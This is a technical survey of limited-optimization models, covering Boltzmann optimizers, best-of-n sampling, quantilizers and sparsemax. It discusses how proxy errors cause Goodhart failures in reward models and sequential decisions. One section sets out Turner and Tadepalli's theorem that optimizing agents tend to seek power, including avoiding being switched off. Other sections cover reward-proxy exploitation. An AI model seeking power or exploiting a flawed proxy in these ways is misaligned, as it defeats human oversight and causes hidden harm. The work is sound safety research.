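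El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between true utility and the proxy among the options that pass. If f is bounded and the error follows a power law, this correlation becomes negative. As a rough rule, they suggest keeping at least a share of options equal to the error's standard deviation divided by that of f. If f and the proxy have a correlation of 0.99, this means keeping at least the top 14%. The rule can be too cautious. In the example above, following it would mean stopping at the top 30%, where average true utility is 0.84, although selecting the top 8% raises it to 0.92.

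They also simulated log-normal errors, and true utility rose, fell and then rose again to a new high. This second rise can't last, because log-normal errors are heavy-tailed and the theorem of Gui and colleagues implies that true utility eventually returns to the base average.

If f has no upper bound, its tail matters too. When f and the error both follow power laws and f has the heavier tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation among the top options approaches 1, so the proxy remains an excellent guide. Kwa and colleagues prove that average true utility returns to its base level if the error's tail is sufficiently regular and heavier than that of f by a large enough factor. If the error's tail shrinks faster than every exponential, true utility grows without limit. Their proof compares options with f below c to those with f above c + 1. The first group needs an error at least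 1 larger to pass the same threshold, and with such a tail, the probability of the larger error relative to the smaller one approaches zero as the threshold rises.

### When the error depends on true utility

Light tails give much less protection if the error depends on f. Suppose the error has a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance s²(f) that varies with true utility. Averaging over the error, the Boltzmann optimizer multiplies the base probability of each level of f by a factor proportional to

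exp(βf + β²s²(f)/2).

For large β the second term dominates, so the agent chooses the options whose scores are least reliable. In one example, correct answers are worth 1 and wrong answers 0, the two are equally common at first, and their error standard deviations are 1 and 1.5. As β grows, the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 60% at β = 0.8, then falls back to 50% at β = 1.6 and to 7% at β = 3. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) shows the same effect in best-of-n sampling, where wrong answers can be selected if their scores vary enough, even if their average score is lower.

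Kwa and colleagues give another example, in which true utility f is standard normal and the error has variance 4 when f lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Average true utility tends to 1 as the threshold rises, not to 0 as they say, because within that range better options need smaller errors to pass. The example still shows that true utility can stay limited even if it has no upper bound and the error is light-tailed with mean zero at every level of f. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence between error and true utility explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true reward fall in their experiments.

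*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and sorts the outcomes of rising thresholds into four kinds.

| Outcome | What happens as the threshold rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays correlated with f, which approaches its maximum | f has a much heavier tail than the error |
| Benign | The correlation vanishes, but f still approaches its maximum | f and the error are normal and independent |
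| Weak | f stays below some level short of its maximum | f is bounded and the error follows a power law |
| Strong | f approaches its minimum | The largest errors go with the worst options |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" for any negative correlation among the top scores, so they call the power-law example strong.

Majka and El-Mhamdi find that when true utility f and error e are normal with covariance c, and f has the larger variance, average true utility grows in proportion to the threshold, with constant (Var(f) + c)/Var(g). If e has the larger variance, Var(f) + c can be negative, and average true utility then falls without limit as the threshold rises. In that case, the proxy g would be negatively correlated with f before any optimization, so a simple test could catch the problem.

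Their strong case is harder to detect from averages. True utility, f, has an exponential distribution, and large errors are more likely when f is small. As the threshold rises, f tends to zero, its lowest value. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse example in which true utility has no lower bound. The error has the same mean and variance at every level of f, but its tail is heavier for worse options, and average true utility falls without limit.

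Maier and colleagues think harm is plausibly the default, partly because of theorems like these, but the theorems don't establish how often real errors have the required dependence. Gui and colleagues looked for this dependence in 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, using 32 answers per prompt. In six combinations, all of which involved writing code, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average. In three of those six, choosing between just two answers already did harm. The other 59 combinations might still fail in larger searches. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, true reward kept rising up to 512 candidates under one heavy-tailed error, although it must eventually return to the base average.

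### Bounded and clipped rewards

Real reward signals can be bounded. A language model with a limited text length can write only finitely many texts, so some text has the highest reward and Z is always finite. Engineers can also clip rewards by replacing every value above a cap T with T. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense, but they count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them over their range.

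Clipping the proxy at T gives the same score to every option that originally scored at least T. In the limit of large β, a Boltzmann optimizer therefore chooses only among those options, with their original relative probabilities. This is the same as selecting with a threshold of T, so the earlier table also gives the limits for clipped proxies. Average true utility approaches 0.92 with a cap of 1.07, just above the highest true utility, and 0.53 with a cap of 10.

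A looser cap also causes problems at a lower β. With a cap of 10, options at or near the cap dominate the optimizer's choices once β reaches about 1.4. With a cap of 1,000, such options are about a million times rarer, but their advantage in utility is about a hundred times larger. By the crossover formula, they therefore dominate at a β of only about 0.03. A generous cap ensures that the optimizer exists, but not that it is useful, and choosing a good cap requires some knowledge of the range of true utility.

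The outcome also depends on whether the designer limits each reward or only the average. Suppose training maximizes a bounded function of the average reward, minus a KL penalty. If the individual rewards are heavy-tailed, the agent can still make their average arbitrarily high with almost no KL divergence from the base model. Kwa and colleagues conclude that every near-optimal agent then has a true utility close to the base model's.

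Clipping can also introduce errors. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. But researchers routinely clip score changes in Atari games to between −1 and 1, and Kwa and colleagues cite this as a case where changing the reward may do no harm. A bound also doesn't make a wrong proxy safe, since the catastrophic proxies of Cross and colleagues take values only between 0 and 1.

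The word "tail" can also mean something different when rewards are bounded. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) scales rewards to between 0 and 1 and calls the distribution heavy-tailed if many answers score close to 1. This corresponds to a small exponent λ in the near-optimal mass, and it doesn't affect whether Z is finite.

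## How does the model work for sequences of decisions?

Most agents make many decisions, and each one changes what they can do next. Two natural ways to extend the Boltzmann formula to such problems are to apply it to each decision in turn or to apply it once to the whole course of events. These methods can lead to very different behaviour when chance affects the outcome.

### The soft Bellman equation

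The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return replaces the target utility, and the base distribution p(a|s) now describes how the agent would act in each state without optimizing.

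Suppose the agent maximizes its expected return minus 1/β for each nat of KL divergence between its policy and the base, discounted in the same way and added up over the states it visits. We can solve this problem backwards. The last decision is a single choice, so the agent follows the Boltzmann formula, and the decision is worth (1/β) ln Z to it. At the decision before that, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the state it leads to. That is again a single choice, with this sum in place of g. Repeating the step gives the soft Bellman equation:

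V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ p(a|s) exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)].

The policy is π_β(a|s) = p(a|s) exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). As β grows, V(s) approaches the largest Q(s, a), which gives the ordinary Bellman equation for a perfect optimizer.

Pitis derives a version without p, in which the agent receives an entropy bonus instead of a penalty for KL divergence. If γ is below 1, each version has exactly one solution. When two guesses for V differ by at most D, applying the right-hand side to both gives results that differ by at most γD, so repeating the calculation converges to the same answer from any starting guess.

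### Whole trajectories and luck

The alternative is to treat a whole trajectory, meaning the full sequence of states and actions, as one option. The agent follows each trajectory with probability proportional to its base probability times the exponential of β times its total reward. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives this distribution by assuming that each step counts as "optimal" with a probability equal to the exponential of its reward, then computing how likely each trajectory is given that every step was optimal.

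In a deterministic environment with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the two methods agree exactly. The soft Bellman policy gives each action probability exp(β(r + V(s′) − V(s))). Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory cancels every V except the first and the last, so the trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of β times its total reward.

In a random environment, the base probability of a trajectory includes the chance events as well as the actions, and the exponential reweights both. The equation for the value of an action becomes

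Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/β) ln E[exp(βV(s′))],

a form that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also gives. For large β, the second term approaches the value of the best state that could follow, however unlikely that state is.

Suppose a controller can send a train along a main line, which is always worth 0.5, or along a shortcut, which is worth 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Without optimization, the controller chooses each route half the time.

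| β | Shortcut, trajectory method | Mean reward | Shortcut, soft Bellman | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.30 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 2.2 | 37.5% | 0.35 | 29% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 94% | 0.13 | 1.8% | 0.49 |
| 20 | 99.95% | 0.10 | 0.03% | 0.50 |

Under the trajectory method, the mean reward peaks at β = 2.2 and then falls towards 0.1, although the reward function contains no error. At β = 10, the shortcut succeeds 99.96% of the time in the reweighted distribution, but a real train that takes it still succeeds only 10% of the time.

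Levine explains this as an agent that believes it can influence chance, with a penalty for departing from the true probabilities. In the example, making the shortcut succeed requires a departure of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. At β = 10 the penalty is 0.23, so the shortcut seems to be worth 0.77, more than the main line. The remedy is to hold the chance probabilities at their true values and let the agent change only its policy. Of the trajectory distributions that satisfy this constraint, the soft Bellman policy produces the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reweighted distribution. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) still lists "optimistic inference" as a known difficulty for planning methods that condition on reaching a goal.

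Text generation avoids the problem as long as the model writes every word, because adding a word to a text involves no randomness from outside the model. *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs* applies the trajectory formula to whole texts, but warns that this introduces a bias when a user supplies the opening. The formula would then shift probability towards openings that make high rewards easy to get, even though the model doesn't choose the opening.

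The two methods also differ when rewards are discounted. Levine treats a discount factor γ as a probability of 1 − γ that the process ends at each step. Even an otherwise deterministic process then has a random ending, and an agent using the trajectory method would act as if it had some control over whether the process continues. The rest of this section uses the soft Bellman equation unless otherwise noted.

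### How return changes with β

Pitis proves that raising β never lowers the expected return from any starting state. Take two values β₁ < β₂, whose policies have expected returns J₁ and J₂ and total KL divergences K₁ and K₂. Each policy is the best one at its own β, so

J₂ − K₂/β₂ ≥ J₁ − K₁/β₂ and J₁ − K₁/β₁ ≥ J₂ − K₂/β₁.

Adding the two inequalities shows that K₂ is at least K₁. The first inequality then shows that J₂ is at least J₁. Pitis states the result for the entropy bonus, but the argument works for any penalty of this kind.

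Pitis also bounds the loss compared with a perfect optimizer. With |A| actions, the entropy bonus is at most ln|A|/β at each step, and its discounted total is at most

ln|A| / (β(1 − γ)).

The agent would never give up more return than it could gain in bonus, so its loss cannot exceed the largest possible gain in bonus. With four actions and γ = 0.99, this bound is 139/β, so β = 139 guarantees a loss of at most 1. For comparison, the return can be as high as 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

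For large β the true loss is much smaller. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the loss shrinks like exp(−βΔ), up to a factor that is a power of β. Here Δ is the smallest return that an agent can lose by taking one suboptimal action and acting perfectly afterwards. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so no better exponential rate is possible. They assume finitely many states and actions, a base policy that gives every action positive probability, and a positive chance of visiting every state.

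A short calculation shows where the exponential comes from and when it starts to help. Let C be the total discounted KL divergence of some perfect policy from the base, starting in state s. The agent could adopt that policy, so V(s) is at most C/β below the best possible return. The KL penalty also means that Q(s, a) is never above its value for a perfect optimizer. An action that loses Δ therefore has a probability of at most

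p(a|s) exp(C − βΔ).

With four equally likely actions and γ = 0.99, C is at most 139. If Δ is 0.1, this bound is uninformative until β reaches about 1,390. At β = 1,600, it limits each suboptimal action's probability to less than one in a billion, while Pitis's bound still allows a loss of 0.09. A long horizon can make the β needed to guarantee near-perfect behaviour much larger, because C grows like 1/(1 − γ).

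Müller and Cayci's proof treats β as time. For a single choice, the logarithm of an option's probability grows with β at a rate equal to the option's value minus the current average. For a policy, the corresponding quantity is an action's advantage, the extra return from taking it once and then following the current policy. They show that the policies for rising β follow the same path as an idealized version of natural policy gradient, a training method for reinforcement learning, with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. That version has no KL penalty, and training for longer has the same effect as raising β.

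### Which optimal policy does the limit select?

Several policies may earn the highest return. Müller and Cayci prove that, as optimization power grows, the model converges to the one with the smallest total KL divergence from the base policy, summed over the states it visits. This policy can differ from the one that chooses among the best actions in each state in proportion to their probabilities under the base policy.

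Suppose an agent picks one of two routes and then one of ten actions, with a uniform base and no discounting. All ten actions earn the full reward on the first route, but only one does on the second. A perfect optimizer is indifferent between the routes. The Boltzmann agent's probability of taking the first route approaches 10/11 as β grows, because earning the reward on the second requires a further ln 10 nats of KL divergence at the next step. The penalty for this divergence shrinks like 1/β, but the policy multiplies differences in value by β, so the effect on the odds never disappears.

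In *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with three states and two actions. In one state the two actions were equally good, but as β grew the agent put almost all its probability on one of them. They propose computing the values with one β and acting with a much lower one, while both go to infinity. The small differences in value then no longer matter, and the limit is the base policy restricted to the best actions in each state.

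When states or actions form a continuum, Jhaveri and colleagues prove that the values converge, with the essential supremum replacing the maximum, as it does for single choices. They know of no general proof that the policies converge.

### When the equation has no solution

Pitis also considers discount factors that depend on the action and can exceed 1, as when an investment makes everything that follows more valuable. His example has one state and two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 10 with a discount factor of γ = 0.5, and the risky one gives −25 with γ = 2. Always choosing the safe action yields 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20. Taking the risky action once and then always choosing the safe one yields −25 + 2 × 20 = 15, so a perfect optimizer avoids the risky action.

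With an entropy bonus, V must satisfy

exp(βV) = exp(β(10 + 0.5V)) + exp(β(−25 + 2V)).

Dividing by exp(βV) and writing u for exp(β(V − 20)/2) gives exp(−5β) = (u − 1)/u³. The right-hand side has a maximum of 4/27, at u = 3/2, so a solution exists only if β is at least ln(27/4)/5, or about 0.38. Below that, the agent takes the risky action so often that every increase in the estimated value of the future leads to a larger one, and the estimates grow without limit.

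Pitis rules out such cases by assuming that preferences satisfy horizon continuity, which means that the far future eventually stops mattering under every policy. This example violates the assumption because an agent that always took the risky action would give ever more weight to later rewards. Under horizon continuity and a technical condition on the values that different policies can produce, the soft Bellman equation has a unique solution at every β.

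The failure also depends on the entropy bonus. Replacing the bonus with a penalty for KL divergence from a uniform base halves each term on the right of the equation for V. The condition then becomes exp(−5β) = (2u − 1)/u³, which has a solution for every positive β.

### The pull towards states with many options

An entropy bonus also gives the agent a reason to enter states that offer many options. Suppose it first chooses between two rooms. The first room leads to a single outcome worth 1, and the second offers 1,000 outcomes worth 0.9 each. Without discounting, the second room has a value of

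0.9 + ln(1,000)/β,

which is above 1 until β exceeds 6.9/0.1, or about 69. This is the crossover formula for a large group of slightly worse options, and the agent behaves as if all 1,001 outcomes had equal base probability.

Now suppose the base distribution gives each room a probability of one half and, once the agent is in the second room, gives each outcome there a probability of 1/1,000. If the model penalizes KL divergence from this base, the second room is worth (1/β) ln(1,000 × exp(0.9β)/1,000) = 0.9, and the agent prefers the first room at every positive β.

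| β | Enters the large room, entropy bonus | Enters the large room, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.7% | 27% |
| 50 | 87% | 0.7% |
| 69 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 4% | 0.005% |

The entropy of a choice among N actions equals ln N minus its KL divergence from the uniform distribution. The entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty plus an extra reward of ln N/β for every state the agent visits. If every state has the same number of actions and the process never ends, the extra reward is the same whatever the agent does, so the entropy bonus and the KL penalty give the same policy. If the agent can end the process early, the extra reward gives it an incentive to continue.

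The number of outcomes no longer matters by itself, but the KL penalty has its own bias against states where only a small share of actions are good. If the second room instead holds one outcome worth 1 and 999 worth nothing, its value is about 1 − 6.9/β, and the agent prefers a guaranteed 0.9 until β reaches about 69.

### Turner and Tadepalli's theorem

The effect of a bonus disappears as β grows, but larger sets of outcomes have another advantage that remains in the limit. They are more likely to contain the outcome the agent values most. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, make this precise by counting utility functions. They extend an earlier result about perfect optimizers to many other kinds of agent, including Boltzmann optimizers.

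In their simplest example, Pac-Man can die to a ghost at once, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. At β = 1, a Boltzmann optimizer with a uniform base over outcomes is more likely to survive than die in four of the six cases. In the other two, death is worth 10 and the agent chooses it 99.3% of the time.

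The general theorem compares two sets of options, A and B, where each option is a guaranteed outcome or a lottery over outcomes. B contains n copies of A if there are n ways of swapping outcomes that each turn A into a part of B without disturbing the other copies. Each swap must also leave the agent's full set of options unchanged. The relabellings of a utility function assign the same utilities to the outcomes in different orders. For any utility function and any positive β, at least n times as many relabellings make a Boltzmann optimizer more likely to choose from B than from A as make it more likely to choose from A than from B.

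The proof turns each relabelling that favours A into n others that favour B. If Pac-Man's death is more likely than survival, swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry makes the cherry as likely as death was, so survival becomes more likely than death. Swapping the utilities of the ghost and the apple has the same effect. The conditions on the swaps ensure that no relabelling is counted twice.

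The theorem needs the uniform base over options. Suppose the base instead gives dying and surviving a probability of one half each, with the surviving half split evenly between two outcomes, and the three utilities are 10, 9 and 0. At β = 0.1, the agent is more likely to die in four of the six relabellings. These are the cases where death has utility 9 or 10, so one of the surviving outcomes has utility 0. Once β exceeds about 0.7, the best outcome has the most influence, and survival is again more likely in most relabellings. The agent in the theorem also chooses once among complete options, so the result doesn't directly describe a policy that applies a softmax at every step.

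Turner and Tadepalli connect larger sets of outcomes with power, because an agent that stays alive and keeps its options open can usually reach more of them. But the share of relabellings for which the theorem's result holds isn't the probability that it holds for a real agent, because designers don't pick reward functions by shuffling utilities at random. A designer who wants an agent to accept being switched off would deliberately choose from the minority. Applying the theorem to real systems would require knowing which goals training tends to produce.

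Training may also fail to respond to a change of reward. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where leaving the first room opens up far more possible final screens than staying. A perfect optimizer would leave under most ways of reassigning the rewards among those screens. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the room under any of the rewards they consider, which give points for collected items. If an algorithm can explore three more rooms and find a sword there, swapping the point values of the sword and the first room's key is enough to make it leave.

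They conjecture from such cases that better training methods will be easier to redirect by changing the reward, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. They also suggest, as speculation, that different rewards would give a trained agent different internal goals. They say their results don't prove that anyone will build an unaligned agent that seeks power, and raise little concern if the agent's goals match human interests or if changing the reward redirects only its immediate actions.

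## Which conclusions change under other models of limited optimization?

Comparing the Boltzmann optimizer with four other models of limited optimization shows which earlier conclusions depend on its exponential weighting.

### Four other rules

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as a safer design for AI systems. It ranks options by target utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, in proportion to base probability. With q = 0.1, each option in the best tenth becomes ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and the rest are never picked. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from Taylor's research institute, suggests using a base distribution that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it.

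Best-of-n sampling, familiar from the reward-model experiments, returns the best of n draws from the base distribution.

An ε-greedy agent takes the best option with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws from the base distribution. At the railway junction with ε = 0.1 and a uniform base, it causes a crash 2.5% of the time, no matter how bad a crash is. Pitis lists ε-greedy choice among the rules that violate IIA. With two options and ε = 0.1, the agent is 19 times as likely to choose the better option as the worse one, but adding a third option that beats both makes it equally likely to choose either of the original two.

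Sparsemax gives option x the probability max(0, βg(x) − τ), where τ is chosen so the probabilities add up to one. It maximizes expected utility minus a penalty on the sum of squared probabilities. At the junction, sparsemax with β = 1 sends both trains straight 57% of the time and never causes a crash. When β is 5 or more, it always picks the best state.

| Rule | Stronger as | Limit for a finite set | What matters about utility |
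|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | β rises | Best options, in base proportions | Size of differences |
| Quantilizer | q falls | The same, reached when q equals their base probability | Ranking |
| Best-of-n | n rises | The same, approached gradually | Ranking |
| ε-greedy | ε falls | A best option | Which option is best |
| Sparsemax | β rises | Best options in equal shares, reached at a finite β | Size of differences |

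The strengths q and n have no units, so rescaling utility doesn't affect them. Cubing every utility would change a Boltzmann optimizer's choices but not a quantilizer's.

### Best-of-n sampling as a Boltzmann optimizer

Let u(x) be the share of the base distribution with lower utility than x, and suppose that there are no ties. If we draw x from the base distribution, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws is the one with the largest u, and the chance that all n draws fall below a given u is uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner:

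n u^(n−1) = n exp((n − 1) ln u).

Best-of-n follows the Boltzmann formula exactly, with a uniform base, utility ln u (where u is an option's quantile), β = n − 1 and Z = 1/n. The median option is 0.69 below the top in utility, but the 99th percentile is only 0.01 below. Best-of-n therefore avoids poor options much more reliably than it distinguishes between excellent ones.

The average of ln u under this density is −1/n, so the earlier identity KL = βE_β[g] − ln Z gives

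KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound when the options are discrete, though many papers on language models treat it as exact. If a model has two equally likely answers, the formula grows without limit as n increases, but the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2. The formula is accurate if n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1.

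### How close is best-of-n to the KL-regularized optimum?

Best-of-n is a Boltzmann optimizer for ln u, but designers usually care about g. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that best-of-n exactly matches a Boltzmann optimizer for g only if g has a maximum and its shortfall from that maximum is exponentially distributed under the base. In that case ln u is linear in g. They also study a discrete version of this case with d equally likely options, where the KL divergence between the two distributions is about n/(8(n − 2)d²), or 0.000016 nats for n = 10 and d = 100.

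For long texts, best-of-n and the Boltzmann optimizer can agree more generally. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a text consists of m independent tokens and that its reward is the sum of the tokens' rewards. It shows that best-of-n with n = exp(mδ) and the Boltzmann optimizer with KL divergence mδ have asymptotically equal expected rewards as m grows. It also shows that if a method stays within the same KL limit and its expected reward is within ε of the optimum, its KL divergence from π_β is at most βε. This bound follows from the earlier proof that π_β maximizes expected utility minus KL/β.

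Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the comparison to texts in which each token depends on recent ones. They prove that the KL divergence between the two distributions, divided by the text length m, tends to zero as m grows, though the total divergence may still increase. The required number of samples n also rises exponentially with length, so a change of 0.1 nats per token over 100 tokens takes about 22,000.

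At small n, the answer depends on how we measure success. The win rate is the chance that a method's answer beats a fresh draw from the base distribution. For best-of-n without ties, it is n/(n + 1), so best-of-10 has a win rate of 90.91%, with a KL divergence of 1.40 nats. A Boltzmann optimizer with utility u achieves the highest possible win rate at that KL divergence, 90.95%. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence has q = 0.25 and a win rate of 87.7%.

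Beirami and colleagues found the same order in their examples. Their version of the quantilizer draws answers until one passes a threshold, which takes 1/q draws on average. It gains less per nat than best-of-n but more per draw. With ten draws on average, it wins 95% of the time.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n is optimal for win rate, up to constant factors, among methods that only sample and score answers. It is not optimal for expected reward, as one would expect, since it ignores how much the scores differ. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a rule that takes these differences into account by choosing among the n candidates with a softmax over their scores. The KL divergence between the Boltzmann optimizer and this rule shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the paper's plotted example, ordinary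 best-of-n was clearly worse than the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence until n reached about 50.

### How much unmodelled harm can each rule cause?

Suppose each option causes some harm c(x), zero or greater, that the target utility leaves out. If a rule never multiplies the base probability of any option by more than R, then

E_π[c] = Σ p(x) (π(x)/p(x)) c(x) ≤ R E_p[c].

Expected harm is at most R times its base value. This bound can't be improved without knowing more about c, because all the harm may come from the option whose probability rises most.

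For a quantilizer, R is 1/q, so choosing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times the base harm. Taylor proved that no other rule with the same limit on R achieves a higher expected utility, because the best an agent can do is raise the probabilities of the top options to the limit until the probabilities sum to 1. For best-of-n, R is at most n, since u can't exceed 1 in the density n u^(n−1). For a Boltzmann optimizer, R is exp(βg_max)/Z(β), which is at most exp(β(g_max − E_p[g])) because Z is at least exp(βE_p[g]). For an ε-greedy agent, R is about (1 − ε)/p(x*), which is very large if the best option x* is rare.

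Sparsemax assumes a uniform base distribution, but it extends to other bases p as p(x) max(0, βg(x) − τ). R is then at most 1 + β(g_max − E_p[g]), which grows linearly with β instead of exponentially.

The table compares the rules in an example with a million equally likely options, whose target utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and whose top-ranked option is a disaster. Each rule is set to average a target utility of 0.95. The last column keeps these settings but raises the disaster's target utility from 1 to 2.

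| Rule | Setting | KL divergence (nats) | Disaster, valued at 1 | Disaster, valued at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | q = 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.0010% | 0.0010% |
| Best-of-n | n = 19 | 2.00 | 0.0019% | 0.0019% |
| Boltzmann | β = 20 | 2.00 | 0.0020% | 99.99% |
| Sparsemax with a base | β = 89 | 2.09 | 0.0013% | 0.010% |
| ε-greedy | ε = 0.1 | 12.1 | 90% | 90% |

When the disaster is worth 1, the Boltzmann optimizer is about as safe as best-of-19. Its R is 20, far below the general bound of exp(10), or about 22,000. But a larger error in one option's value can make it choose the disaster almost every time. The same error doesn't affect the quantilizer or best-of-n, because they depend only on how the options rank and the disaster already ranked highest.

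A limit on KL divergence protects much less than a limit on R. A distribution with a KL divergence of 2 nats can choose a one-in-a-million disaster about 18% of the time, while a quantilizer with the same divergence chooses it at most 0.0007% of the time. Penalizing each unusual action separately can protect even less. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, points out that an agent that maximizes utility minus such a penalty tends to settle on a single action, whose hidden harm may be unlimited.

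### Which conclusions carry over?

On a finite set of options, all these rules fit the general definition of an optimizer from Cross and colleagues, provided sparsemax includes a base distribution. Under each rule, probability therefore concentrates on the best options as the rule's strength grows. If a proxy has a single best state, probability concentrates on that state even if it is terrible for people.

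Quantilizers also fail as q approaches zero, so they are protective only if someone keeps q well above zero. In the junction example with a wrongly valued crash whose base probability is one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1/3 achieves a mean human value of 0.90 and crashes the trains three times in a million. With q = one in a million, it always crashes them. The Boltzmann optimizer also reaches 0.90, at β = 40, but it crashes the trains about 50 times as often as the quantilizer with q = 1/3.

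The curvature formula for tied peaks also holds for quantilizers and best-of-n. Like Boltzmann optimizers, they multiply the probabilities of equally good options by the same factor, so as they concentrate near the maximum, each peak's share depends on how much base probability lies near its top. The earlier split of 91% to 9% between peaks with curvatures of 1 and 100 therefore holds under all three rules, although the general definition doesn't guarantee it.

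Boltzmann optimizers, best-of-n and quantilizers require very different parameter changes for the same improvement, but the same increase in KL divergence. For a smooth peak with 100 dials, halving the expected shortfall requires doubling β for a Boltzmann optimizer, multiplying n by 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) for best-of-n, or dividing q by 2⁵⁰ for a quantilizer. Each of these changes raises the KL divergence by about 35 nats.

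Other results depend on the exponential. For example, an error independent of true utility never makes a Boltzmann optimizer's average true utility fall as β rises. The proof relies on exp(βg) splitting into two factors. Suppose half of all options have a true utility of 1 and the rest 0, and an independent error adds 1.5 to one option in ten. The Boltzmann optimizer's average true utility rises with β throughout. For a quantilizer, the average is 0.91 at q = 55%, falls to 0.50 at q = 10%, then rises to 1 at q = 5%. For best-of-n, it reaches 0.80 at n = 4 and dips to 0.74 at n = 13 before approaching 1.

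The tail conditions also apply only to exponential weighting. Quantilizers and best-of-n exist for every distribution of utility, including heavy-tailed ones for which Z is infinite. The earlier results about keeping only options above a threshold are about quantilizers, where q is the share of options that pass. A fixed q also rules out the jackpot distributions that achieve huge expected utility with almost no KL divergence, because a quantilizer can multiply an option's probability by at most 1/q. The most extreme jackpot distribution in the earlier table multiplied the probability of its jackpots by about 7 × 10¹⁹.

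Crossovers occur under every rule, but under a quantilizer or best-of-n their location doesn't depend on the size of the better group's advantage. However large that advantage, a better group with a small base probability m gets half of a quantilizer's choices at q = 2m, and half of best-of-n's at about n = 0.69/m. A designer using either rule who knows that disasters are rarer than some m can therefore keep optimization well below the crossover, while a designer using a Boltzmann optimizer also needs to know how badly the proxy overvalues disasters.

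### Choosing a cap

Carey's post offers a way to choose q. Suppose true utility is target utility minus a hidden harm whose average is k under the base distribution. A quantilizer's expected true utility is then at least its expected target utility minus k/q. If target utility is spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the base, this guarantee is

1 − q/2 − k/q,

which is highest at q = √(2k). With k = 0.005, the best q is 0.1 and guarantees 0.90, compared with 0.495 for the base distribution. If k is 0.5 or more, the agent should use q = 1 and simply imitate the base.

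A designer could estimate k by comparing the proxy with human judgements on a sample from the base distribution, then use a statistical bound on the average error to set q. The agent could then optimize harder as the proxy improved. If the designer also knows how uncertain the proxy is about each option, the best distribution may not be a quantilizer, because it can leave out the highest-scoring options if their scores are too uncertain. Estimating k from a sample can miss rare harms. A one-in-a-million action with a harm of 10,000 adds 0.01 to k, but a sample of 100,000 actions has about a 90% chance of missing it.

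The guarantee also assumes that the proxy leaves out only harms. Ordinary actions can also have large hidden benefits, and a quantilizer may discard the actions whose benefits offset the harms of other actions. Carey shows that only imitation has a guarantee if hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, an assumption Carey considers more realistic for a fully general, autonomous task. If hidden losses can't exceed a fixed amount, plain maximization can be the better choice.

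Repeated decisions weaken the cap further. Suppose an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1, prefers larger ones, and causes harm only if both exceed 0.875. If it quantilizes each choice separately, with a uniform base and q = 1/8, it causes 64 times the base harm. Applying the same q to pairs of numbers limits the factor to 8. Separate quantilizing keeps the original bound if harm adds up over decisions, but the bound can fail if harm comes from a combination of choices that are harmless individually. The same problem affects best-of-n when a system applies it to successive blocks of text. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally achieves similar trade-offs with n a tenth as large, but the bounds for the blocks multiply. Choosing the best of four candidates for each of ten blocks can make a particular text about a million times more likely.

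A cap also limits what the agent can achieve. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 and a base of human actions performs roughly like the best of a hundred human attempts. To find a plan that people would produce once in a trillion attempts, it needs a q close to one in a trillion. A developer whose rivals use no cap therefore has a reason to keep lowering q, even though each reduction weakens the bound on harm by the same factor.

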